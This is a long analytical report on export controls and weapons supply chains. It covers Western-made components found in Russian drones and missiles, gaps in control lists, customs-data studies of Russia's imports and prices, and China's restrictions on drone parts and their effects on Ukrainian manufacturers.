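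Some recovered parts are finished civilian products. UNITED24 Media reports that the Geran series has used the Raspberry Pi 4, a British hobby computer, since about 2023. Yurchenko describes eight prepaid SIM cards from one Lithuanian brand, which Ukrainian investigators recovered from drones launched in 2025. The cards had been bought and activated in 2024. People buy prepaid SIM cards without applying for an export licence. A SIM card lets a drone send its position and video over the mobile network, and a foreign card makes this harder for Ukraine to notice.

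Nvidia's Jetson is the product that has attracted the most attention. The American chip company sells this computer module, which is about the size of a bank card, for robots and smart cameras. It can serve as the second computer that some drones carry to recognise targets. The Institute for Science and International Security earlier identified one in Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone. DroneXL (2025) describes another in a small computer from the Chinese firm Leetop, which was inside a V2U, a drone that Russia used near Sumy. Tom's Hardware reports that a version of the Shahed called the MS001 also had one.

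In August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* added the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile to the weapons known to contain Jetson modules. HotHardware reported that investigators identified the module from the marking on its processor. That model came out a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, so it cannot be stock from before the halt, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Nvidia's explanation was that many resellers offer used Jetsons.

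The Ukrainian agency said only that the module "may indicate" artificial intelligence in the missile. A Jetson can run many kinds of software, so its presence doesn't show what Russia had installed. It is also hard to judge how common the modules are. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, searched the Ukrainian database in November and found nine Nvidia entries among 6,377, spread over seven types of weapon. An entry records that a part was present in a weapon, but does not appear to show how many weapons of that type contain the part.

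### What control lists cover

Governments restrict most dual-use exports through lists of technical limits. Experts from a group of countries agree on the limits, each government writes them into its own law, and a company needs a licence to export anything that exceeds them. The limits have to be high enough that ordinary trade doesn't need a licence.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, sets its limits by range and payload. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres, and members are expected to refuse nearly all exports of these. Category II includes systems with the same range but a smaller payload, and leaves members more discretion. The Shahed 136 falls into Category II because it can reportedly fly up to 2,000 kilometres but carries much less than 500 kilograms. The founders were concerned with missiles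 that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and a drone that carries a grenade 10 kilometres falls well short of both categories. According to the preliminary analysis that Hayes cites, few of the Shahed's parts meet the regime's thresholds either.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use goods in general, sets lower limits. Its entry for civilian drones applies to aircraft that can fly beyond the pilot's sight and stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. DJI rates its Mavic 3 for 46 minutes of flight and winds of 12 metres a second, or 43.2 kilometres an hour, just under the wind limit. FPV drones fall outside the entry because their batteries run out well before 30 minutes.

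Wassenaar treats chips similarly. One of its main processor entries covers chips rated to work above 125°C or below −55°C, which suits military and space equipment. An ordinary industrial microcontroller is typically rated from −40°C to 85°C, which is enough for a washing machine or a drone flying a few hundred metres above a battlefield. If the entry included such chips, every appliance maker would need licences. Hayes considers export controls impractical for goods this common, especially small hobby drones and their parts.

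Lists of military goods don't help much either. The test in EU law is whether an aircraft was "specially designed or modified for military use". Many drones don't meet it until someone attaches the explosive, usually just before the flight and long after the exporter has sold the drone.

### Catch-all clauses and the CHP list

Because control lists are incomplete, most export laws also have a catch-all clause. It requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned it, that the buyer intends a prohibited use. The United States classifies most unlisted goods as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence unless the buyer or the use is prohibited.

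Since 2022 these general rules have mattered less for direct sales to Russia, because the US and its allies have also restricted exports of ordinary chips there. But a wholesaler in Hong Kong can still order the same chips, usually without a licence. The catch-all clause applies only if the seller knows, or has been warned, about the wholesaler's Russian customer, and a seller who asks few questions seldom finds out.

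The clauses also have narrower gaps. The EU's version covers military use in a country under an arms embargo, but its definition excludes the EU's own embargo on China because that embargo began under the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. An American clause on drones and missiles is broader in that it also covers unlisted goods. But it applies to 22 countries, and Hayes notes that only two of them are among the destinations that worry the compilers of the common high priority (CHP) list.

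The EU, US, UK and Japan designed the CHP list specifically in response to Russia's war. It names 50 types of goods by customs code, in four tiers, with integrated circuits in the first. It is meant to show companies which orders to examine most carefully, and to make it harder for them to claim ignorance later. It does not create a licence requirement.

CAR checked the list against parts from Shahed-type drones, a Kh-69 and a North Korean missile. Fewer than 10% of the parts fell outside the list. More than a quarter of the Shahed parts and about 40% of the Kh-69 parts were in its first tier. The match is approximate, because exporters can often put the same chip under more than one customs code. Even so, it suggests that the list covers the right kinds of goods, many of which export officials had hardly watched before the war.

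Hayes is more critical and calls the list poorly targeted, because a customs code covers a whole family of chips and a company that sells a few cheap parts to many buyers has to investigate every buyer or none. He also objects that British officials use the list to enforce controls indirectly, by asking exporters to prove their diligence under threat of prosecution. His main criticism is that factories outside the participating countries make many, perhaps most, of the simpler goods on the list. Ukrainian examinations of wreckage support this for the Geran-2, whose electronics are mostly Chinese, but less so for the newest drones, in which American brands predominate.

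### Where the parts leave legal trade

CAR has found no evidence that any of the roughly 300 manufacturers in its data exported missile or drone parts directly to Russia after the invasion, or knew beforehand how the buyers would use them. The parts are typically diverted later in the supply chain, often at the distributor. A chipmaker sells in bulk to a few large distributors, which sell to smaller ones, which sell to wholesalers and online shops. Every sale before the one that sends the part to Russia can be legal.

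In January 2025 CAR asked an EU company how its signal relay had ended up in a North Korean missile. The company replied that it made the relay for many industries and sold it through several distributors, that the parts had no serial numbers, and that it could not track resales, including those online.

CAR got further in tracing two components from another European company, found in North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine in 2024. The company had exported them legally in December 2017 and April 2021 to a distributor in Hong Kong, which named three wholesalers in China as the customers. One of the wholesalers had taken part in trade fairs between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and the former North Korean leader Kim Jong-il had reportedly visited it. Finding these links required someone to look up the wholesaler named in the paperwork. Another of the three was linked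 to parts found in both March and September 2024, and such overlaps let investigators identify sellers worth stopping.

CAR traced hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different makers, back to a handful of large distributors. This suggests that a few companies could block many routes by checking their customers better. According to Hayes, however, distributors usually lack the information needed to recognise a suspicious order, though the original manufacturer often has it.

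Information about export controls can also get lost when parts are resold. The UK still controls exports of aircraft parts to Iran under rules from the 1980s. Companies that never trade with Iran seldom record this in their systems, because doing so costs money and brings them no benefit. The next buyer then has no sign that the part is controlled, and can plausibly plead ignorance if it sends the part to Iran.

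Most of the middlemen are commercial dealers, though a few, like Iran's front company Sahara Thunder, belong to a defence ministry. Blocking one often moves the trade to another. The US sanctioned Russia's Morion, whose oscillators CAR found in several types of missile and drone, in October 2024, and the EU did so in February 2025. Morion kept importing parts through a company in China that the US had sanctioned but the EU had not.

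Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told Yurchenko that Western parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries. Each one adds a margin and some delay, though customs data are a better guide to how much. The longer chain also makes prosecution harder. A dealer weighs the risk of a fine against the profit from a small shipment. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) lists six American corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, worth $5.6 million in total. In the same period, two companies paid a total of $347 million over exports to China. Nvidia has said it would cut off any Jetson distributor that breaks American export rules. That threat deters a dealer who depends on Nvidia more than it deters someone selling used modules online.

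Hayes proposes a new control, starting with drone parts, that would apply to any item, listed or not, when the exporter has reason to suspect a forbidden use. Exporters would then have less to gain by not asking how an item will be used. He concedes that the control would not affect parts made in countries that don't take part.

### Limits of the evidence

Wreckage comes only from weapons that Russia managed to build. Suppose a factory planned 1,000 drones with 100 foreign chips each, and a control let through 60,000 chips instead of 100,000. The factory would build 600 drones, and each would still contain 100 foreign chips. An investigator who opened 20 wrecks would get the same result as without the control. The high foreign share in Shaheds is therefore evidence that Russia depends on foreign parts, which could mean that a better control would reduce production as easily as it could mean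 that existing controls have failed.

A recovered part does not reveal what Russia paid for it. A chip bought at ten times the usual price looks the same as one bought at list price, and the Russian transistors in the Kh-69 do not show whether they were cheaper, more expensive or worse than the imports they replaced.

Manufacturers have confirmed to CAR that some parts in its collection are counterfeit, and whoever prints a false brand on a chip can also print a false date. Of the three makers of the dated parts in the August Geran-4, two gave general answers and one did not reply, so none confirmed or denied that the parts were genuine. The seven parts dated 2026 are unlikely all to be fakes, but the evidence would be stronger if a maker had matched one to its records. Even a genuine brand shows only the company's home country, and many chip designers have their products made elsewhere.

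CAR sees only part of what Ukraine recovers, and the condition of the wrecks varies widely. A drone that crashes in a field leaves more readable chips than a missile that explodes, so the drone and missile samples may differ for reasons unrelated to their suppliers. Ukrainian officials say that American parts make up 72% of the foreign parts in Russian precision weapons, while CAR finds American brands on a third of all parts in Russian missiles and drones. Part of the gap exists because CAR's total also includes Russian and unidentified parts. Counting only foreign parts, CAR's figures would put the American share between half and 63%.

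The largest numbers are estimates. Ukraine said it had identified over 100,000 foreign-made components in the weapons Russia used in one attack in October 2025. *German parts make their way into Russian drones* (Oshuev and Berdnyk, 2026) mentions hundreds of thousands of German parts. Nobody can have examined that many components, since the official database had only about 6,000 entries a year later. The totals must come from multiplying the number of parts in a typical weapon by the number of weapons launched, so they depend on a few dismantled weapons being typical of the rest.

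## Customs records: what Western export controls did to Russia's imports

Economists have used customs records to estimate how many parts failed to reach Russia and what Russia paid for those that arrived, because wreckage can't show either. Their main difficulty is that Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures after the invasion.

### Counting imports without Russian statistics

Most studies use mirror statistics, which estimate a country's imports from what its trading partners report exporting to it. This works well for Germany or Japan, but some countries that matter more report little. The United Arab Emirates publishes no figures by product, although Ukraine's KSE Institute found that it supplied about 5% of Russia's imports of CHP goods in 2023. Kazakhstan's figures end in February 2024. Governments also have a reason to hide this trade, because the US may penalise the companies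 involved. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) compared partners' reports with Russian records in the KSE Institute series *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* and found that the reports understate the trade, probably most for China and Hong Kong.

Several teams have obtained Russian customs records, which list each shipment's buyer, weight, price and country of manufacture. The available copies are incomplete after 2023.

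The other difficulty is separating the effect of the export bans from the effect of the war. Trade with Russia also fell because banks stopped payments and Western companies left. Economists therefore compare banned goods with goods that remained legal, before and after the invasion. Suppose a country's exports to Russia of a banned product fall from $100 million to $20 million, while its exports of a permitted product fall from $100 million to $50 million. Without the ban, exports of the banned product would probably have fallen to $50 million as well. The ban then accounts for the further 60% drop, from $50 million to $20 million.

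This method assumes that imports of both products would have changed in the same way without the ban. That is doubtful in wartime, because governments banned the goods that Russian arms factories wanted more of.

### The fall in direct exports

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026), a paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, applies this comparison to EU exports of about 5,200 types of goods to 230 destinations from 2019 to 2024. The model accounts for changes that affected all trade with one country, or all trade in one product, in a given year.

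The model uses logarithms because trade flows range from a few thousand dollars to billions, so its coefficients must be converted into percentages. For all sanctioned goods, the coefficient is −1.307. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of −1.307 gives 0.27, so the EU exported 27% of what the model would otherwise predict, a fall of 73%. For the 50 types of CHP goods, the coefficient is −2.765, so exports were about 6% of the predicted level. Ito reports this as a 93% fall, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 89% to 96%.

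Russian customs records show that the bans stopped most direct trade. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues matched these records with the ban lists of 35 countries in *Trade Sanctions* (2025). Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by an average of 62% after the invasion, and by almost 80% by the end of 2023. In a revised version that December, they lowered the average estimate to 55%. Some trade continued because the bans have exemptions and some cover only part of a customs code.

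### Who replaced the Western suppliers

According to Ito, EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by $20.2 billion in 2022. China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea replaced about half of that in the same year, and in 2023 they offset the EU's reduction almost completely. But Ito's chart shows year-on-year changes, so the 2023 result may refer only to that year's further decline. In that case, part of the 2022 gap remained.

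Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief from the French economic institute CEPII, compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023 product by product. Additional supplies from non-sanctioning countries fully replaced the lost ones for 73% of CHP products, compared with 37% of all sanctioned products. This suggests that Russian buyers put most effort into the goods their arms industry needed. However, these percentages weight every product equally, so a minor type of bearing counts as much as processors.

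Egorov and colleagues found less replacement for sanctioned goods as a whole. Total imports of these goods were 27% lower than the comparison with other goods would predict, so the new routes made up only about half of the loss. But imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence links to Russian weapons did not fall significantly. Their value rose relative to other goods, and the value of semiconductor imports reached about twice its 2021 level.

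KSE Institute's figures are the most favourable to the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, report that the value of Russia's CHP imports was down by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

China's share of Russia's imports of parts for transmitters, radars and displays rose from 39% to 81%, but the value of its sales fell by more than half because total imports shrank even more. China did replace Western suppliers of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, and provided 95% of Russia's imports of them in 2025. It could not do the same for processors and other integrated circuits. Russia used to buy most of these from the Netherlands, about $20 million worth a month in 2021. These purchases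 rose to $63 million that December, apparently to build a stockpile before the invasion. Hong Kong is now the largest supplier, but its reported monthly sales are lower than Dutch sales used to be.

Trade through new routes can also fall quickly. In 2023, India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of CHP goods, including electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a reported US Treasury warning in July that Indian banks risked sanctions if they handled payments for such trade. The warning may have reduced this trade more in two months than adding goods to a control list would have, although Russia could still turn to other suppliers.

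### The same goods by another route

Researchers disagree about whether Russia more often replaced German parts with Chinese ones or bought the German parts through Turkey. The difference matters because only China could stop the supply of Chinese parts, while the manufacturer and the German authorities could still intervene in sales through Turkey.

Ito tested whether countries that imported more of a product from the EU also exported more of it to Russia. They did, but the link was weak. For most countries, 1% more imports from the EU went with only 0.02% to 0.03% more exports to Russia. The link was stronger for CHP goods traded through India (0.09%) and Turkey (0.08%), but still weak. Ito concludes that the new suppliers mostly sold goods from outside the EU.

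Egorov and colleagues used the country of manufacture listed in the Russian records and reached almost the opposite conclusion. They found that nearly all of the increase in Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from friendly countries was in goods made elsewhere, mostly in countries that had imposed sanctions. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, in *Escaping Protectionism*, also used Russian records and found substantial imports of such goods through intermediary countries.

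Part of the difference is that Ito looked only for goods from the EU. An American company's chip from a factory in Taiwan can reach Russia through Hong Kong without entering Europe. China and Turkey also buy so much from the EU that the goods passed on to Russia would hardly change the totals. The Russian records are better evidence on this question, especially since importers had good reason to conceal a Western origin. But the records end in 2023, and Chinese goods may have replaced more of the Western ones since then, as they have in the wreckage of the Geran-2.

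### What Russia pays

An export control that fails to stop a purchase may still raise its price. *From Sanctions to Price Surges* (2025), by the Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola, compares the prices that exporters in China and Turkey, which are outside the sanctions coalition, charged Russian and other customers. It also compares the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods.

Between 2021 and 2024, the prices of Chinese goods under Western export controls rose by 87% for Russia and 9% for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). The 87% is a median (Fortune, 2025). On the same dollar budget, a Russian company could therefore buy about 47% less in 2024 than in 2021, and a customer elsewhere about 8% less. Turkish exporters charged Russia 25% to 55% more than other markets for sanctioned goods.

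For example, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the number of bearings fell by 13%. If Russia had bought 100 bearings for $100 in 2021, it would have bought 87 for $176 in 2024. The price per bearing would have about doubled, from $1 to $2.02. The dollar value alone would give the false impression that the trade was booming.

Russia also found other sellers, so the 13% does not mean that the country ran short of bearings. Risinger and colleagues think Russia's imports of bearings, optical parts and similar components have probably declined little. Malaysia supplied $20 million worth of these goods in August 2024, before its sales collapsed. Thailand also became an important source. Its exports of all CHP goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month it reported.

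Emlinger and Lefebvre found that prices on arrival in Russia rose even more steeply for CHP goods from non-sanctioning countries, by 122% in 2022–2024. The brief attributes the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters' profit margins, since Western competitors had left the market. For CHP goods, however, it estimates that exporters raised their prices by about 45%, while the ratio of the price on arrival to the price at departure rose by 53%. Together these account for the 122% increase (1.45 × 1.53 ≈ 2.22), so more than half of the rise occurred between departure and arrival. That part includes freight and insurance, and may also reflect middlemen's fees or false declarations.

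Risinger and Hilgenstock measure how much more Russia pays than other buyers for the same type of goods. This premium reached about 300% on Chinese CHP goods in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers. But across all of Russia's suppliers, the premium over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined.

Both figures can be right because they use different benchmarks. If a Chinese factory sells a part to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, Russia pays a premium of 300%. But if importers worldwide pay an average of $3 for this type of part, because many buy more expensive Western versions, Russia pays only 33% above the world price. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that in 2021, before the war, Russia paid sanctioning countries 78% more than it paid other countries for the same type of product. Russia also buys some CHP goods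 from suppliers outside China at or below world prices, which lowers the overall premium.

The 300% is an imperfect measure of what the controls cost Russia. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller quantities. Each customs code also covers both cheap and expensive goods, so a shift towards the expensive ones looks like a price rise. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes and warn that the results depend heavily on how they average the prices.

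The effect of the export controls is clearest for computer-controlled machine tools, which Russia had bought almost entirely from coalition countries. The premium on Chinese machine tools was modest before the war and settled near 300% in 2025. Even so, machine tools are the only group of common high-priority (CHP) goods that Russia now imports more of than before the war.

### Why the results differ

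| Study | Records | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian, to October 2023 | 45 CHP codes | Value of imports down 10% |
| Egorov and colleagues | Russian, to December 2023 | All sanctioned goods | Imports 27% below the expected level |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Russian and partners', to June 2024 | 50 CHP codes | Volumes of 73% of products fully replaced |
| Ito | Partners', to 2024 | All sanctioned goods | Value of lost EU exports half replaced in 2022 |
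| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Partners', to 2025 | 50 CHP codes | Value of imports down by more than half |

The first and last rows both come from KSE Institute researchers. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) found that monthly imports of 45 types of CHP goods averaged $932 million in 2023, only 10% below the pre-war level. They used Russian records, which include shipments that partner countries leave out. Partner reports suggest that Hong Kong has not replaced the Dutch chip supply, whereas Russian records show that the value of semiconductor imports doubled. Missing reports therefore probably account for part of the gap between a 10% fall and a fall of more than half. They matter less for sanctioned goods as a whole, for which Egorov and colleagues found only a slightly larger fall when they repeated their estimate with partner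 reports.

The 10% drop also depends on the choice of pre-war period. bne IntelliNews measures it against average imports of $1.04 billion a month from January 2021 to February 2022. That period includes the last quarter of 2021, when imports averaged $1.59 billion a month as Russia prepared for the war. Without that quarter, the pre-war average would be about $890 million a month, and 2023 imports would be about 5% above it.

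The value and quantity of imports can also diverge. If prices double, a buyer who spends 10% less gets 55% fewer goods. But many records lack an item count, and weight is a poor guide to value because a kilogram of chips may be worth thousands of times as much as a kilogram of bearings. Neither measure captures quality. Egorov and colleagues found that by 2023 the price per kilogram of sanctioned goods as a whole had not risen more than that of other goods. They suggest that Russia may have switched to cheaper or worse versions, which would hide price increases.

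### Failure, or a tax and a delay

The argument that controls failed relies mostly on import totals. Aris (2024), in *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*, reports an estimate by the Brussels think tank Bruegel that Russia imported $12.5 billion of technology in 2023, only 2% less than in 2021. The lack of any significant fall in imports of weapons components is stronger evidence, because the controls mainly targeted them.

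But Russia's 2021 imports are a poor guide to what it would have bought in 2023 without controls. Its arms factories were expanding and would probably have ordered far more than in peacetime, so imports at the 2021 level could still be well below what the army wanted. Egorov and colleagues therefore compare similar products within the same quarter, which makes their finding on weapons components harder to dismiss, though extra demand for those particular parts could still hide an effect.

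The controls can instead be seen as a tax and a delay. The evidence for a tax is good. Three teams using different methods found that Russia pays more for these goods, and two found that the increase was much larger than for other buyers or other goods. The controls are probably not the only cause, because a country at war buys in a hurry and would pay more anyway. But Chinese sellers could hardly have charged four times the usual price if German and Dutch competitors had still been selling.

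The delay caused by export controls seems to have lasted months. Russia's imports of common high-priority (CHP) goods fell to well under half of their pre-war average immediately after the invasion and recovered, largely through China, by late 2022. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of a banned product from friendly countries rose noticeably only about four months after the first ban. That gave Russia's opponents some time in 2022, but once a company has found a new supplier, it doesn't have to search again unless someone closes the route, as seems to have happened in India.

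The harm higher import prices do to Russia depends on whether it runs short of money before it runs short of parts. A senior Western sanctions official told the Financial Times that higher prices limit Russia's access to sensitive technology. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, concludes that sanctions have raised Russia's costs but cannot replace financial and military support for Ukraine. The price data fit the finding of higher costs better than the claims that the controls were useless or that they cut Russia off.

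Western export controls have also made Russia depend on one supplier, China. A source close to the Russian government told Reuters that without Chinese technology, Russia could not have made "a single missile, let alone a drone". This may be an exaggeration, but the trade figures support the general point. China can now do more than the sanctions coalition to slow the transfer of civilian parts into Russian weapons, and its exporters profit from the trade.

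### From imports to drones

None of these studies measures drone production. The CHP list covers network equipment, bearings and machine tools as well as chips, and most of these goods have many uses outside drones. The customs code for processors, for example, covers those used in washing machines as well as those used in flight controllers. If imports under that code fall by half, drone makers may have lost half their supply, or none if the government served them first and left appliance makers short.

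Russian drone output kept growing while the premium on Chinese goods peaked, though output might have grown faster with cheaper parts. Drones need few chips compared with the rest of the economy, so a state that gives them priority can supply them even when its total chip supply falls.

Egorov and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on production by matching the customs records with the accounts of Russian companies. Companies that had imported later-banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue compared with similar companies, and those with military contracts were affected about as much as the rest. But the researchers counted any company that had ever taken part in a military contract, more than 24,000 in all. These companies may sell the army anything from boots to missiles, and their accounts do not show which products they made less of.

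## Manufacturer surveys and prices: what China's limits on drone parts did

China dominates the production of small drones and their parts, and since 2023 it has restricted exports of both. Most of the rules formally treat Russia and Ukraine alike. Nearly all the evidence that the restrictions have hindered an army comes from Ukraine, whose drone makers have told researchers about late deliveries, higher prices and idle production lines. Ukraine's drone output multiplied in the same years, so it is unclear how much harm the controls did.

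### The Chinese measures

The table's dates up to 2025 come mainly from the Snake Island Institute. Those for 2026 come from three reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua: *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) and *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026).

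| Date | What China restricted | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Long-range drones over 7 kg, to Russia and Ukraine | Ban |
| September 2023 | Certain drone engines, thermal cameras, radars, targeting lasers and radios | Licence |
| September 2024 | Revised standards for drone parts | Licence |
| Late 2024 | Batteries for the American drone maker Skydio | Sanctions on one company |
| April 2025 | Several rare earth metals and some magnets | Licence |
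| June 2026 | All dual-use items, to ten American organisations | Ban |
| August 2026 | Listed drones and parts, to the United States | Stricter licence review |
| November 2026 | Revised list, including certain engines, radios, motors, speed controllers and autopilots | Licence |

Accounts of the September 2024 change differ. Snake Island describes a wide restriction on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras that effectively cut Ukraine off. The ministry's statement, as reported in The News International's *China to adjust drone export controls*, described a milder change that lifted temporary controls on some consumer drones and adjusted the standards for thermal cameras and targeting lasers. Both accounts may be accurate if customs officers began to check parcels more strictly than the published list required. Snake Island says the worst disruption was to motors,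 cameras and radio modules sent by parcel post.

China's sanctions on Skydio are the clearest case of a cut-off slowing a drone maker. The company was meant to be an American alternative to Chinese manufacturers, but it bought essential batteries from China. When the supply stopped, it had to look for new suppliers and ration batteries to its customers, including the US military. Snake Island dates the cut-off to the days before the US election in November 2024, and Tollast to December. The batteries used the same kind of cells as electric cars, so other factories could make them, but Skydio could not switch immediately. Neither source estimates how many drones Skydio delivered late.

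The April 2025 rules affected the magnets in drone motors. Some defence contractors reported being offered samarium, a rare earth, at 60 times its normal price, and the prices of other rare earths rose fivefold. These increases are a poor guide to drone motor prices, because small drones use neodymium magnets and samarium goes into a different type. China announced broader rare earth restrictions that October, according to FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine's Surging Drone Industry* (2025). A year later it offered the European Union easier export approvals for magnets, WallStreetCN reports. Meanwhile, the ministry had strengthened its system for reporting breaches of the mineral controls, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

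Trade disputes explain some of the measures better than the war does. *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US* (2026) describes the August rules as part of a response to an American ban on certain foreign robots and power inverters, and to the blacklisting of more than 40 Chinese companies. McNabb (2026), in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, expects the August rules to make things harder for American drone makers, who are already adapting to changes in US rules.

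### Licences and bans

A ban stops every lawful sale to the buyer or country it names. In June 2026, for example, China barred its exporters from sending any dual-use item to the American drone companies Red Cat and Teal Drones. Under a licensing rule, the exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce, which can approve the sale, refuse it or take a long time to decide. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, explained this distinction to the state-run Global Times (Chen 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). A ministry spokesperson promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Xinhua.

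Licensing gives officials more discretion than a ban. They can approve one buyer's motors in a week and delay another's for three months without changing the law. There seem to be no public figures on how many applications the ministry approves for buyers in Russia and Ukraine, so outsiders have to infer its policy from which parts arrive.

The revised list of November 2026 sets several levels of scrutiny. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026), lets exporters of certain drones that can fly for between 30 minutes and three hours simply register each shipment. Companies with a good compliance record and regular customers can qualify for a general licence. For most other listed items, exporters need approval for each sale. The August rules don't allow these simpler procedures for shipments to the United States.

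Licensing can also delay goods that don't need a licence, including parts for Ukrainian workshops. An exporter whose product is close to a threshold has to declare its specifications and mark it as uncontrolled. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the shipment until they have settled the question.

### What Ukrainian manufacturers reported

The Snake Island Institute polled 30 manufacturers in 2025, and 12 reported delays in deliveries from China. Seven named problems with customs or logistics. Asked about difficulties in general, 11 complained of expensive components, ten of disrupted logistics, nine of customs delays and nine of unreliable suppliers. All but one of the companies imported at least some parts from China, and the institute says 23 planned to stop if competitive alternatives became available.

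The poll found that delays were common, but the published results do not include how long they lasted or how many drones companies failed to build as a result. Eighteen companies did not report delays from China. One respondent said there was almost no delay on the Chinese side, though colleagues had told him that some factories put their orders behind large Russian ones. Another had a friendly factory in China. The sample does not appear to be random, because the institute approached the companies jointly with their trade association. It also includes makers of ground robots and jammers.

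The institute also held 13 hour-long interviews. Its report mentions stalled production lines but not how many stopped or for how long.

Snake Island took the best-known figure, that prices tripled, from a February 2024 press report, not from the poll. In that report, Ukrainian manufacturers said that Chinese flight controllers had become very hard to get and that some components cost three times as much. The report appeared seven months before the September 2024 rules, so those rules can't have caused the increase. By mid-2025, Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items and citing the cost and risk of obtaining licences.

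Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone, gave a much lower figure. He said importing through a third country added only 1% to 2% to the price and that the delay was the bigger problem. His figure was the added cost of importing that way, whereas the tripled prices were what factories charged for particular parts. A company could face both increases, or avoid the tripled price by choosing another part.

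One of the report's examples is from the American market, where the price of high-end thermal modules rose from $400–500 to more than $1,500. American tariffs on Chinese drones also rose to about 170% in April 2025, so the price increase does not show what Ukraine paid.

Tollast's 18 interviews, most of them with people outside Ukraine's factories, concern the cost of replacing Chinese parts. Certain non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as the Chinese ones. The US Army's budget request for 2026 lists six FPV drones with a controller and goggles at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone, compared with roughly $500 for a Ukrainian one. Small orders and American wages, as well as non-Chinese parts, raise the American price. Tollast nevertheless concludes that Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's model of cheap mass-produced drones in the near term. Tollast considers NATO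 countries more exposed because they would have trouble replacing Chinese parts if supplies ran short.

Finished camera drones were a greater problem, because a workshop can replace a Chinese motor in an FPV drone but can't easily build a Mavic. RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales* reported in July 2025 that Ukrainian units were increasingly short of Mavics and might soon have none.

### Slower growth or a fall

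Ukraine's recorded imports of drone parts rose in the first years of the controls. They were worth $3.2 million between January and June 2023 and $14.4 million in the following six months, when China began to require licences for engines and radios. In 2024 they were 7.7 times as high as in 2023.

Higher prices explain only some of this increase. Even if every part had tripled in price, which nobody claims, Ukraine would still have imported more than two and a half times as many parts. Imports of lithium battery cells and packs, which customs officers count by the piece, rose from 23.5 million in 2023 to 55.9 million in 2024, though this includes batteries for other uses. Part of the recorded rise in drone parts may also come from a change in how importers declared goods, because Ukraine exempted drones and their components from VAT and customs duty in mid-2023.

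China's share of these imports fell from nearly 90% by value in early 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and EU suppliers provided most of the rest. But Ukrainian companies were buying Chinese parts through intermediaries in Poland and other countries, and 29 of the 30 companies in the poll still imported from China. The fall therefore probably reflects both a real shift to non-Chinese parts and Chinese parts arriving through intermediaries.

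Ukraine's drone output also grew, from 800,000 in 2023 to more than 4 million in 2025. The Chinese measures therefore did not halt the industry, though output might have grown faster without them. Growth slowed, with output rising to 2.75 times the previous year's level in 2024 and about 1.8 times in 2025. It would probably have slowed anyway from a larger base, and Ukraine's own certification requirements, introduced at the end of 2024, may also have slowed it.

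Production lines can stall even while yearly output rises. For example, a workshop that builds 1,000 FPV drones a month uses 4,000 motors. If deliveries suddenly take four weeks longer, it may have nothing to build for a month. It can then return to full production by ordering a month earlier, but it has to pay for an extra 4,000 motors in advance, or $60,000 at $15 each. A constant delay therefore interrupts production once but ties up the company's money from then on. Unpredictable delays are worse because the company has to keep a larger stock or risk stopping again. Small workshops suffer most because they have the least cash.

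It is hard to measure the effect of China's limits by comparing Ukrainian drone makers that depend on China with similar ones that don't, because almost all of them do. Researchers have compared restricted parts with unrestricted ones month by month for Russia's imports, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Ukraine.

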